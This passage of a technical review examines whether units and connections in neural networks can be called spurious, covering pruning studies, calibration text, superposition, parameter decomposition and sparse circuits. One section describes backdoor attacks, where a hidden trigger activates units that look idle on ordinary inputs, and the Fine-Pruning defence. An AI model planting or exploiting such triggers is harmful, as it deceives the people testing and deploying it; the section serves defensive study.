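Here P_G(v) is the probability the full model gives to v as the next token, P_T(v) is the probability the trace gives it, and the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both. Suppose the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the trace gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Then δ = ½(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3, although both give the same token the highest probability.

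The *density* of the computation is the area under the curve of the error δ plotted against the share of edges in the trace. If a few edges are enough to make δ small, the curve drops early and the density is close to 0. If δ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as edges are added, the density is 0.5.

On average, the curve was close to a straight line in all 13 models, with no size at which a trace suddenly became enough. In OLMo2-7B, traces with about 30 percent of the edges could typically reproduce the model's most likely next token, but matching the full set of probabilities required most of the graph. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that language models generally compute densely.

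Density also varied a good deal between fragments. For OLMo2-7B, it was 0.5 for a fragment about a critic's opinion of some music and 0.8 for one about the history of mathematics in social analysis. The same fragments tended to be dense in different models. The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, so some of the variation comes from the text itself.

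To check the method, the researchers ran OLMo2-7B on 1,000 fragments. Their traces reproduced the output better than random connected traces of the same size, and removing the traced edges did more damage than removing random edges. These checks show that the method finds edges that matter, but a better search might find smaller traces. Setting edges to zero may also put the model into states it never normally reaches, which could make its computation look denser than it is.

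In a second experiment, five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters continued 660 short prompts by 30 tokens each, and the researchers estimated how a word's frequency and position affected the density of the computation. Rarer words had denser computations in all five models. Density fell as the context grew longer in three models, and position made little difference in the other two. A test that uses common words in long passages may therefore make more of a network look unnecessary than a test that uses rare words with little context.

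### Why both sets of figures can be right

Dense computation need not contradict the finding that an input can skip 95 percent of the feed-forward units, because Kervadec and colleagues count a layer's whole feed-forward part as one edge per token. Even if only 5 percent of its units contribute to the output, that edge has to stay in the trace and counts in full. Their result therefore mostly concerns attention and provides little evidence about single units. If a layer has 32 heads and a token can read from 20 tokens, 640 attention edges lead into that token, compared with one feed-forward edge.

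This doesn't explain the difference for attention, since skipping 80 percent of the heads would also remove 80 percent of the attention edges. The studies' different goals matter here, because Liu and colleagues wanted similar predictions and equal benchmark scores, while Kervadec and colleagues wanted the same probability for every possible next token. The second goal is much stricter, since Kervadec and colleagues found that 30 percent of the edges were often enough to preserve the top token alone.

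Liu and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. With the predictors in use, the largest model's perplexity went from 10.82 to 10.80 when it skipped 85 percent of its feed-forward units, and to 10.87 when it instead skipped half of its heads. But perplexity is an average over many tokens, so, like test accuracy, it can hide changes that cancel out. The models also differ: OPT has ReLU units, while the newer models have smoother ones. Neither study ran both tests on the same model, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes.

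### Rare and difficult examples

If different inputs need different parts of a network, permanently deleting parts should badly hurt performance on some inputs while barely changing the average. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found this pattern in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each of several levels of pruning, which gradually removed the smallest weights during training. For each test image, they compared the label most unpruned networks chose with the label most pruned networks chose. The table gives their results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

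| Weights removed (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Classes significantly affected | Images with a different majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.68 | | |
| 30 | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50 | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70 | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90 | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90 percent of the weights lowered average accuracy by only four points but changed the majority label for a tenth of the images. The losses were concentrated in fewer classes than the gains. Pruning also made the networks less robust to changes in the images. At 90 percent pruning, they were 40 percent less accurate than the unpruned networks on images with a kind of speckled noise, and 8 percent less accurate on images with altered brightness.

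The affected images were hard to begin with. The unpruned networks classified about 40 percent of them correctly, compared with 77 percent of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged that 44 percent of the affected images required telling similar categories apart and 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the other images in each case. So in some cases pruning hadn't made the networks lose a correct answer, because the label itself was doubtful.

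Much of the table's count at light pruning may come from chance differences between groups of networks. When Hooker and colleagues only rounded the weights to 16-bit numbers, accuracy stayed at 76.65 percent, yet the majority label changed for 2,019 images, more than after they removed 30 percent of the weights. Chance is a poor explanation for the rise to 5,136, but the pruning took place during training, so the remaining weights had time to adapt. The study therefore doesn't show that the deleted weights had helped to classify those images.

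In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with two kinds of language model, eight pruning methods and four collections of text. The affected examples were longer and harder to read than average, and they came from both common and rare categories, but not the most common ones. Some of them look ordinary. For example, the unpruned models inferred from "A woman is painting a mural of a woman's face" that there is a woman painting, but the pruned models classified this as a contradiction. Pruning lowered accuracy much more on the affected examples than on the whole test set, partly because the researchers had selected examples on which the pruned and unpruned models disagreed.

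Light pruning of current models can also fail to reveal the damage that heavier pruning will do. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* counts the programming problems that a model solves at least once in 512 attempts. After 10 percent of the feed-forward layers was pruned, the model kept about 98 percent of its original score on the harder benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and 99 percent on the easier one, HumanEval+. After 30 percent pruning, it kept 68 percent on the harder benchmark and 97.5 percent on the easier one.

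### How the test inputs change the verdict

Engineers who prune a trained language model usually use a small sample of text, called a *calibration set*, to decide what to delete. Wanda, a common method, scores each connection by multiplying the size of its weight by the strength of its input signal over the calibration set. If that signal is zero throughout the set, the connection's score is zero no matter how large its weight.

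Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, measured how much the choice of calibration text matters. They removed 60 percent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with another standard method, SparseGPT, and changed only the calibration text, always using 128 sequences. The table shows the percentage of its original performance that the model retained.

| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
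|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The choice of calibration text hardly affected scores on common-sense tests. But a model pruned with web pages could no longer write code, while one pruned with a mixture containing extra code kept 60 percent of its coding ability. Part of this gap may arise because SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to suit the calibration text. With Wanda, which deletes weights without adjusting the others, the same change of text raised the retained coding ability from 1.3 to only 14.7 percent.

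Some judgments of irrelevance depend less on the input than others. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that the choice of calibration text greatly affected sentiment classification but had little effect on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) ranks individual neurons on two calibration sets and groups them by how stable their rank is.

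Even with a well-chosen source of text, the size of the sample limits what a test can show. The formula given above for silent units, (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a unit turns out not to be needed on any of n independent inputs, if p is the share of inputs on which it is needed. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

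The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 128 sequences the limit is about 2.3 percent, and for 5,000 it is 0.06 percent.

This limit applies to a unit chosen before the test. Pruning tests many units at once, and some will look unnecessary by chance. If each of a million units were needed on 2.3 percent of sequences, about 50,000 of them would still appear unnecessary in a test with 128 sequences. To hold for all million units together with 95 percent confidence, the limit must be about 17/n for n sequences, or 13 percent for 128.

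Neither limit applies to inputs from another source. If a unit is needed for every computer program but for no web page, then p is zero for web pages, and an engineer who tested only web pages would never discover what the unit is for.

### Units that respond to a hidden trigger

Backdoor attacks exploit this gap. An attacker trains a network to behave normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, which the people testing the network don't know about. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) builds on an earlier finding that the trigger activates units that are dormant on ordinary inputs. Someone testing the network with only ordinary inputs would class those units as spurious, although the attack depends on them.

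A defender can use the same fact to counter the attack by removing units one at a time, starting with those least active on ordinary inputs. At first nothing changes, because the removed units are idle with or without the trigger. Then the defender reaches units that respond only to the trigger, and the attack begins to fail while accuracy on ordinary inputs is maintained. Finally the defender reaches units that the network uses for ordinary inputs, and stops when accuracy drops. In the experiments, the attack's success rate didn't drop until the defender had removed between 68 and 82 percent of the units, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was still close to the original at that point.

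The network can do everything it is supposed to do without the trigger units. They are spurious in the sense that their effect is unhelpful, but they do have an effect.

### Are some units unneeded on every realistic input?

The first neurons that the defender removes were idle on both ordinary and triggered inputs. This suggests, against the view, that there can be units that no realistic input needs, even if different inputs need different units. An engineer who deletes those units is not overlooking rare inputs that need them.

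Several findings support this reply. One is Voita and colleagues' count of silent neurons in OPT, described above. In the calibration experiment, the model that Xu, Xing and colleagues pruned with the equal mixture kept 98 percent of its overall performance when they removed 30 percent of the weights instead of 60. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that a method that deletes whole layers selected the same layers regardless of the calibration text, though another method was highly sensitive to the text.

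Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, identified the 40 percent of feed-forward units in Llama 3.2 3B that were most active on each of three tasks (question answering, summarising and translating). Any two of these groups shared about 70 percent of their members, compared with the 40 percent expected by chance, and about 60 percent of each group belonged to all three, so roughly 40 percent of the units were in none of the groups. Those units may still do something, since a unit can rank low on all three tasks but have a small effect on each, or be active on tasks that weren't tested.

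A better test would be to keep adding inputs and see whether the set of units needed at least once stops growing. Liu and colleagues did something like this by counting the parts used by at least one input in a batch. The count grew more slowly than the batch, which they take as a sign that inputs share a common core. But slow growth alone doesn't show that some units will never be used. If each input used a random 5 percent of the units, 8 inputs would use 34 percent and 32 inputs would use 81 percent. That count also grows more slowly than the batch, yet 100 inputs would use more than 99 percent of the units.

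Supporters of the relative view can accept that some units are unneeded on every realistic input, because "realistic" already specifies a set of inputs. They object to calling a unit unneeded without specifying such a set. The realistic inputs change when people start using a model trained on web pages to write programs, or when someone sends it a trigger, and a unit that was safe to delete may no longer be.

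## The view that single units are the wrong things to judge

The two views above differ over which inputs a judgment of irrelevance can cover, but both apply that judgment to single units and connections. The third view is that these are the wrong parts to judge, because a trained network usually spreads each piece of information over many units.

### Information spread over many units

The idea is older than today's networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast two ways of storing items. In a *local representation*, each item has its own unit. In a *distributed representation*, each item corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.

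The researchers trained a small network to give the meanings of 20 three-letter words. Thirty input units stood for letters in particular positions, and 30 output units stood for elements of meaning. The two groups were connected only through 20 units in the middle. The researchers assigned the meanings at random, so words with similar spellings were no more likely to have similar meanings. After long training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time.

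With one middle unit removed, the network failed in 140 of 10,000 tests. Removing a unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, which researchers call *graceful degradation*. If each word had had its own middle unit, the network would have lost one word completely and failed in about 500 tests. In 83 of the 140 failures, the output was exactly the meaning of another word, because the output units influence one another and tend to settle into a familiar pattern.

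If an engineer tested these units by removing them one at a time and tolerated an error rate of 2 percent, a typical middle unit would seem unnecessary. Yet the 20 units together are the only connection between the inputs and the outputs, so they carry all the information that links spelling to meaning.

A second experiment shows how widely the words share connections. Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and then retrained the network on most of the words. The omitted words also improved substantially, even though their meanings were unrelated to those of the others, because retraining removed noise from connections that all the words used.

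Sharing of this kind works only if the things to be stored are *sparse*, meaning that few of them are present at once. Hinton and colleagues show this for a simplified network in which an element of meaning turns on only if every active middle unit supports it. Let p be the share of words whose meaning includes that element, w the number of words each middle unit serves, and u the number of middle units active for each word. The chance that the element turns on when it shouldn't is

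f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1)]^u

With w = 40 and u = 10, the network stores four words for every middle unit. If each element belongs to 1 percent of meanings, f is about 0.000013. At 20 percent, f rises to 0.998 and the output is useless.

### Three features in two units

Interpretability researchers now usually discuss the matter in terms of *features*, the properties of the input that a network represents, and *superposition*, the representation of more features than there are units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in ordinary training. They generated artificial features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A network had to squeeze these features into a smaller number of hidden units and then recover them:

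h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h the list of hidden values, x′ the recovered features and b a list of biases. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and the network uses the same direction to recover it.

When the features were usually present, the trained network kept only the most important ones, as many as it had hidden units. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular to one another, which networks without the ReLU never did.

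For three equally important and equally rare features in two hidden units, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The storage directions are then three vectors of length 1, set 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866),  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

To recover feature i, the network takes the dot product of wᵢ and h and applies a ReLU (the biases are zero here). The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

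If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, h = (1, 0). The three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, h = (0.5, 0.866), the totals are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The nonzero outputs correspond to the right features but are half the correct values. The table also shows what happens when one hidden unit is set to zero.

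| Features present | Outputs of the intact network | Outputs without the first hidden unit | Outputs without the second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

Removing the second hidden unit doesn't change the output when feature 1 occurs alone, but the unit is essential when feature 2 occurs alone. Without it, outputs 2 and 3 are both 0.25, the same as when feature 3 occurs alone, so the output no longer shows which of the two features is present. The unit is also irrelevant when features 2 and 3 occur together, because their contributions to it cancel out. Looking at the features explains these results better than asking whether the second unit is spurious.

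The links between features also depend on the input. The −0.5 is a *virtual weight*, the direct effect of one feature on another's output. When only one feature is present, the ReLU turns the −0.5 output into zero, but when two are present, the link halves both outputs. Olah and colleagues would call it an interference weight, since the network has it only because the features share hidden units. An engineer can't simply remove it. Cutting the connection from feature 2 to the first hidden unit would stop feature 2 from reducing output 1, but it would also lower feature 2's own output from 1 to 0.75.

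Whether the triangle is worth this damage depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present, with value 1, in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. A network that gave features 1 and 2 a unit each and dropped feature 3 would have an average squared error of 0.01. The triangle's average error would be about 0.00015, some 66 times smaller. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, the triangle's average error would rise to 0.56, and dropping feature 3 would be slightly better, at 0.5.

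Another difficulty with judging the hidden units is that the verdict depends partly on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary. Rotating all three directions by 90 degrees, so that w₁ becomes (0, 1), leaves every product between them unchanged. The intact network then gives the same outputs for every input, but the last two columns of the table change places, so removing the second unit now erases feature 1. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that in a layer with no activation function, one can transform the values and undo the transformation in the next set of weights without changing what the model computes. The same difficulty therefore applies to units in any such layer.

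This argument doesn't extend to a layer whose units each apply a ReLU, because rotating the axes there would change the function. Features sometimes line up with those axes; Elhage and colleagues mention units in image networks that respond cleanly to curves. Superposition doesn't undermine the proofs by Serra and colleagues either, since a ReLU unit that never fires plays no part in representing any feature. The view is therefore best understood as a claim about units that do something.

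### How far the toy model carries over

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks. Real units often respond to several apparently unrelated things, as superposition would predict, but this could also happen in a network with fewer features than units if the features don't align with individual units.

The toy model also assumes that features occur mostly independently. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same form on real text. Its features were 10,000 common words, each recorded as present or absent in a passage, and it had far fewer hidden units than words. With a small hidden layer, or with a penalty on large weights, the network stored related words in similar directions. The presence of "December" then helped the network recover "Christmas", which often occurs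 in the same passages.

The overlap between those two directions usually pushes the output the right way, so the ReLU doesn't have to remove it. Even when we judge features instead of units, then, a link isn't spurious merely because it arises from shared space.

### Judging pieces of the weights

Features describe what a network represents, but the weights do the computing, and someone who wants to know which parts are spurious needs parts of the weights to judge. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, propose learning those parts from the network itself. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices:

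W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each U_c and each V_c is a list of numbers. The product U_cV_cᵀ is a *rank-one* matrix, called a *subcomponent*. It multiplies the incoming activations by the entries of V_c, sums the products, and adds U_c times that sum to the full matrix's output. A single connection is a special case in which U_c and V_c each have only one nonzero entry. All the incoming connections of one unit also form a rank-one matrix. The method can therefore return ordinary units and connections if those are the network's natural parts, but it doesn't assume that they are.

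In the three-feature example, the matrix that leads to the hidden units splits naturally into three subcomponents, one for each feature. The second multiplies w₂ by the value of feature 2. When feature 2 is absent, this product is zero, so removing the subcomponent changes nothing. When feature 2 is present alone, removing the subcomponent erases the feature. The judgment now matches whether the feature is present, which it didn't for either hidden unit. The matrix has three subcomponents but only two rows, so the method has to allow more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns.

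SPD gives each subcomponent a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1, which varies from input to input. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output on that input. If g is 1, removing it should change the output. Measuring this directly would take far too many trials, so a small auxiliary network predicts g. Training repeats the following steps:

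1. The auxiliary network predicts g for every subcomponent on the current input.
2. The algorithm draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r.
3. It runs the network with these altered weights and compares the output with the original network's output on the same input.
4. It adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network to reduce the difference.

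A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Predicting g = 1 everywhere would otherwise work perfectly well, so a penalty on the sum of gᵖ, for some positive power p, pushes the predictions towards zero. Another penalty keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The researchers apply the comparison in step 3 both to the whole network and to one layer at a time.

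The random strengths make the test much stricter than removing everything with g = 0 at once. In the six-unit network near the start, u5 and u6 cancel each other, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, but keeping one at full strength and the other at half strength changes it. Two subcomponents that cancel like this therefore both count as important under the definition, even though the network would behave identically without the pair.

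Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD only on toy models, including the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, because they knew in advance what the right pieces of these models were. SPD recovered those pieces in every case.

### A language model in 9,972 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a small language model. They found random ablation was no longer enough, because unless the altered network matches the original perfectly, a few combinations of strengths can do great damage even when the average over random combinations looks fine. Their successor method, VPD (for "adversarial parameter decomposition"), adds *adversarial* ablation. An optimiser adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents, step by step, to make the output as different as possible from the original, and training then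 reduces that difference.

VPD also adds a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important. The penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency, to break up subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If one subcomponent is fully important 1,000 times in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. If the jobs are split between two subcomponents that are each important 500 times, the total falls to about 8,970. Splitting a single job would instead double the penalty if both halves were necessary all 1,000 times, so the penalty discourages such splits.

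This gives five training objectives, together with the random ablations, the penalty on importance and a penalty on whatever part of each matrix the subcomponents leave out. The leftover part always counts as unimportant, so the network should work without it.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on a mixed collection of text. They split its 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert tokens to numbers and back) into 38,912 subcomponents. Of these, 9,972 were *alive*, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The table shows how many subcomponents the model needed for a single token.

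| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Important at an average position | Share of those alive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1 |

The other 28,940 subcomponents are spare capacity of the method, not spurious parts of the network. The researchers choose the number of subcomponents before training starts and set it higher than needed. Those that training leaves unused do not correspond to anything in the original weights.

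The researchers checked this by repeating the decomposition with half, the same, twice and four times as many subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive each time, by a slightly different count. If the unused ones were spurious parts of the network, using more subcomponents would have added tens of thousands of spurious parts to a network that hadn't changed.

Throwing them away would not make the network smaller either. Each subcomponent of this model consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so the 9,972 that are alive contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total. The matrices they replace contain about 28 million. Judging units is more useful to an engineer who wants a smaller or faster model, because a unit can be deleted along with its rows and columns of weights.

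About 205 of the 9,972 live subcomponents are important at an average position, and the set changes from one position to the next. This agrees with the relative view, because even after replacing units with better parts, we still have to specify the input to say whether a part matters. A few subcomponents are exceptions. Two in the second layer's attention, for example, are important at 96.7 and 99.8 percent of positions.

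That pair is also the best example of a mechanism spread across several of the usual units, in this case attention heads. Several heads in the layer attend to recent tokens, one of them strongly enough that researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution to the attention scores, all of these heads stopped attending to recent tokens. Removing other subcomponents of the same matrix barely changed the average attention. Someone who judged the heads one by one would therefore see only fragments of the mechanism.

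If a subcomponent is a separate mechanism, an engineer should be able to change it without disturbing much else. The researchers tested this on what they admit was an easy case. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, and it had fewer side effects across the whole dataset than a conventional adjustment trained on 10 examples, but more than a conventional adjustment trained on 947.

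### What the important pieces leave out

A small set of important subcomponents means little unless it reproduces the model's behaviour. The next table gives the model's loss on new text under several ways of treating the subcomponents, always without the leftover part of each matrix. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it first reached the same loss.

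| Treatment of the subcomponents | Loss | Share of original training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| Keep all | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Random strength between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Keep only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Keep only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3 |
| Set each to strength g | 2.99 | 9.4 |
| Keep only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

With only the important subcomponents in place, the loss rises by 0.23, which means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a fifth on a geometric average. This is no worse than the results of comparable methods. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to replace just one layer of GPT-4 with a simpler substitute, which reduced the model's performance to what it would reach with about 10 percent of its training. But the 205 subcomponents only approximate the model.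 When Kervadec and colleagues tried to preserve the full set of probabilities, they found that most of a model's edges were necessary.

The model also does better with the unimportant subcomponents at random strengths than with all of them removed (third and fourth rows of the table). Together they still contribute something, even if each one contributes almost nothing at a given position.

The results under adversarial ablation are much worse. The researchers measured the *KL divergence* between the original predictions and the altered ones:

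D = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

Here P(v) is the probability that the original model gives to token v, Q(v) is the probability from the altered model, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. When the optimiser had 20 steps to find damaging strengths, the divergence was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 with 40 steps, 3.84 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. A divergence of 40 means that the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original. The optimiser weakened only subcomponents that the method had classed as unimportant.

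Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack. Suppose a model contains 10,000 circuits that are inactive on some input, and each adds a small error of 0.01 to the output, half of them upwards and half downwards. Together, the errors cancel. An optimiser that removes only the downward ones leaves a total error of 50, yet it seems wrong to say that the model was using any of those circuits. To limit this problem, the researchers make the optimiser choose one set of strengths for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit accidents in a single text.

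This is a fair defence against demanding perfect robustness, but it doesn't establish how much robustness is enough, and they say they have no fully satisfying answer. They expect better training to make the decomposition substantially more robust. In their results, "unimportant" means that the model holds up under random weakening of the subcomponent and under a short search for harmful combinations. That is weaker than the guarantee Hadad and colleagues get from a verifier, which rules out any counterexample in a stated region.

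The number of subcomponents needed for an explanation also depends on the test. The researchers looked for the subcomponents that make the model predict a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". When they removed all the others completely, 14 were enough, but those 14 failed altogether under adversarial ablation. When they used adversarial ablation during the search, on the same text cut off after "u", they needed 162.

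Another drawback is the size of the auxiliary network that predicts importance. Going by its published dimensions, it has more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their model as still small, and they have not yet shown that the method works on a large one.

### Training networks whose units can be judged

Superposition is a result of training, so another option is to train networks differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train language models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units,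 so it may again make sense to judge single units.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it while every unit outside the circuit was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

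One circuit determines whether the model closes a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (units and similar elements) and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another distinguishes the two kinds of mark, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which 32 are irrelevant to this task but may matter for other code.

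A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Gao and colleagues gave the unpruned model long lists, and it made the predicted mistake. This result is better evidence than the circuit's small size because it covers inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

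Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best ones. Although the method is meant to make units easier to judge, training also leaves many dead neurons, which are plainly useless. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread across several units that also do other work. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two, but those results are preliminary.

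Small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Weight-sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits that looked understandable, but several tests suggested that the circuits didn't always reflect what the full model was doing.

Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to predict "is" instead of "he" after a sentence opening with a man's name, and "when" instead of "she" after one opening with a woman's name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. So by choosing which nodes to remove, the search can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do.

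Even when the task was genuine, some nodes worked differently in the pruned model. One responded to questions there but not in the original model. In another circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the text, whereas in the original model it focused on the person's name.

The clearest failure appeared on new inputs. Drori searched for circuits using sentences with two people of opposite sex, in which the model has to choose the pronoun that matches the first person. A circuit can also get these right by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. Of 100 searches, 77 produced a circuit with a low loss, but many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on sentences with two people of the same sex. The full model was right 81 percent of the time, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut. The failing circuits had left out a part of the model that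 it uses to match the pronoun to the first person, and testing them on the original sentences couldn't have revealed the omission.

Drori blames the search for circuits, not the sparse training. Drori set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The findings therefore don't prove that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing values with averages is an imperfect test.

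A commenter on Drori's post reports a similar problem in their own work on parameter decomposition. If a search may remove any set of nodes completely, it can pick sets whose effects cancel to give the right answer. The commenter's remedy is to remove random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit. Drori proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether weight-sparse models still have the smaller circuits.

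## Whether activity or removal shows that a unit matters

Drori found that the result of removing a unit can depend on the value that replaces it. Most of the studies of efficient inference described earlier chose units by ranking their activity, which is much faster to measure than the effect of removal. Different methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same unit matters for the same input.

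### Measuring activity

Let a(x) be a unit's activation on input x. For a single input, the simplest measure is the size of a(x). Over a set of inputs, researchers use the mean activation, E[a(X)], or the firing frequency, which is the share of inputs with a(X) > 0. These measures take very little compute, because one run of the network on an input gives the activations of all its units.

Neither the mean nor the frequency takes account of the weights that a unit's output passes through. The pruning method Wanda does. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, write its score for the connection from unit j to unit i as

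S = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of unit j's squared activations over the calibration set, so the score describes that set of inputs as a whole. For a single input, it reduces to |W_ij · a_j(x)|, the size of the signal the connection delivers. It doesn't measure how unit i or the rest of the network responds to that signal.

### Measuring the effect of removal

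Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons in 1989 why a unit with large outgoing weights may be irrelevant. Its effects on later units may cancel out. Those units may be close to their maximum or minimum output, or may have weak outgoing connections themselves. The unit may also be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it. They therefore defined the relevance of unit i by removal:

ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

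where E is the network's error over the whole training set. In one demonstration, a network had four inputs, and the first was enough to determine the right answer. Training still gave the third input a weight about a quarter as large as the first one's, because the two were correlated. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, but removing the third raised it by only 0.06.

Computing ρ exactly takes a pass through the training set for every unit. To save time, Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying each unit's output by a number α, which is 1 in the normal network and 0 when the unit is gone. They then estimated ρ_i from the slope of the error at α = 1:

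ρ_i ≈ −∂E/∂α_i

The estimate can go wrong if the error flattens near zero, as squared error does. One of their networks learned a rule that covered 15 of 16 inputs and an exception for the remaining one, with a hidden unit for each. With absolute error, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which put the units in the wrong order. Even the correct order holds only on average, since the network needs the exception unit for the remaining input.

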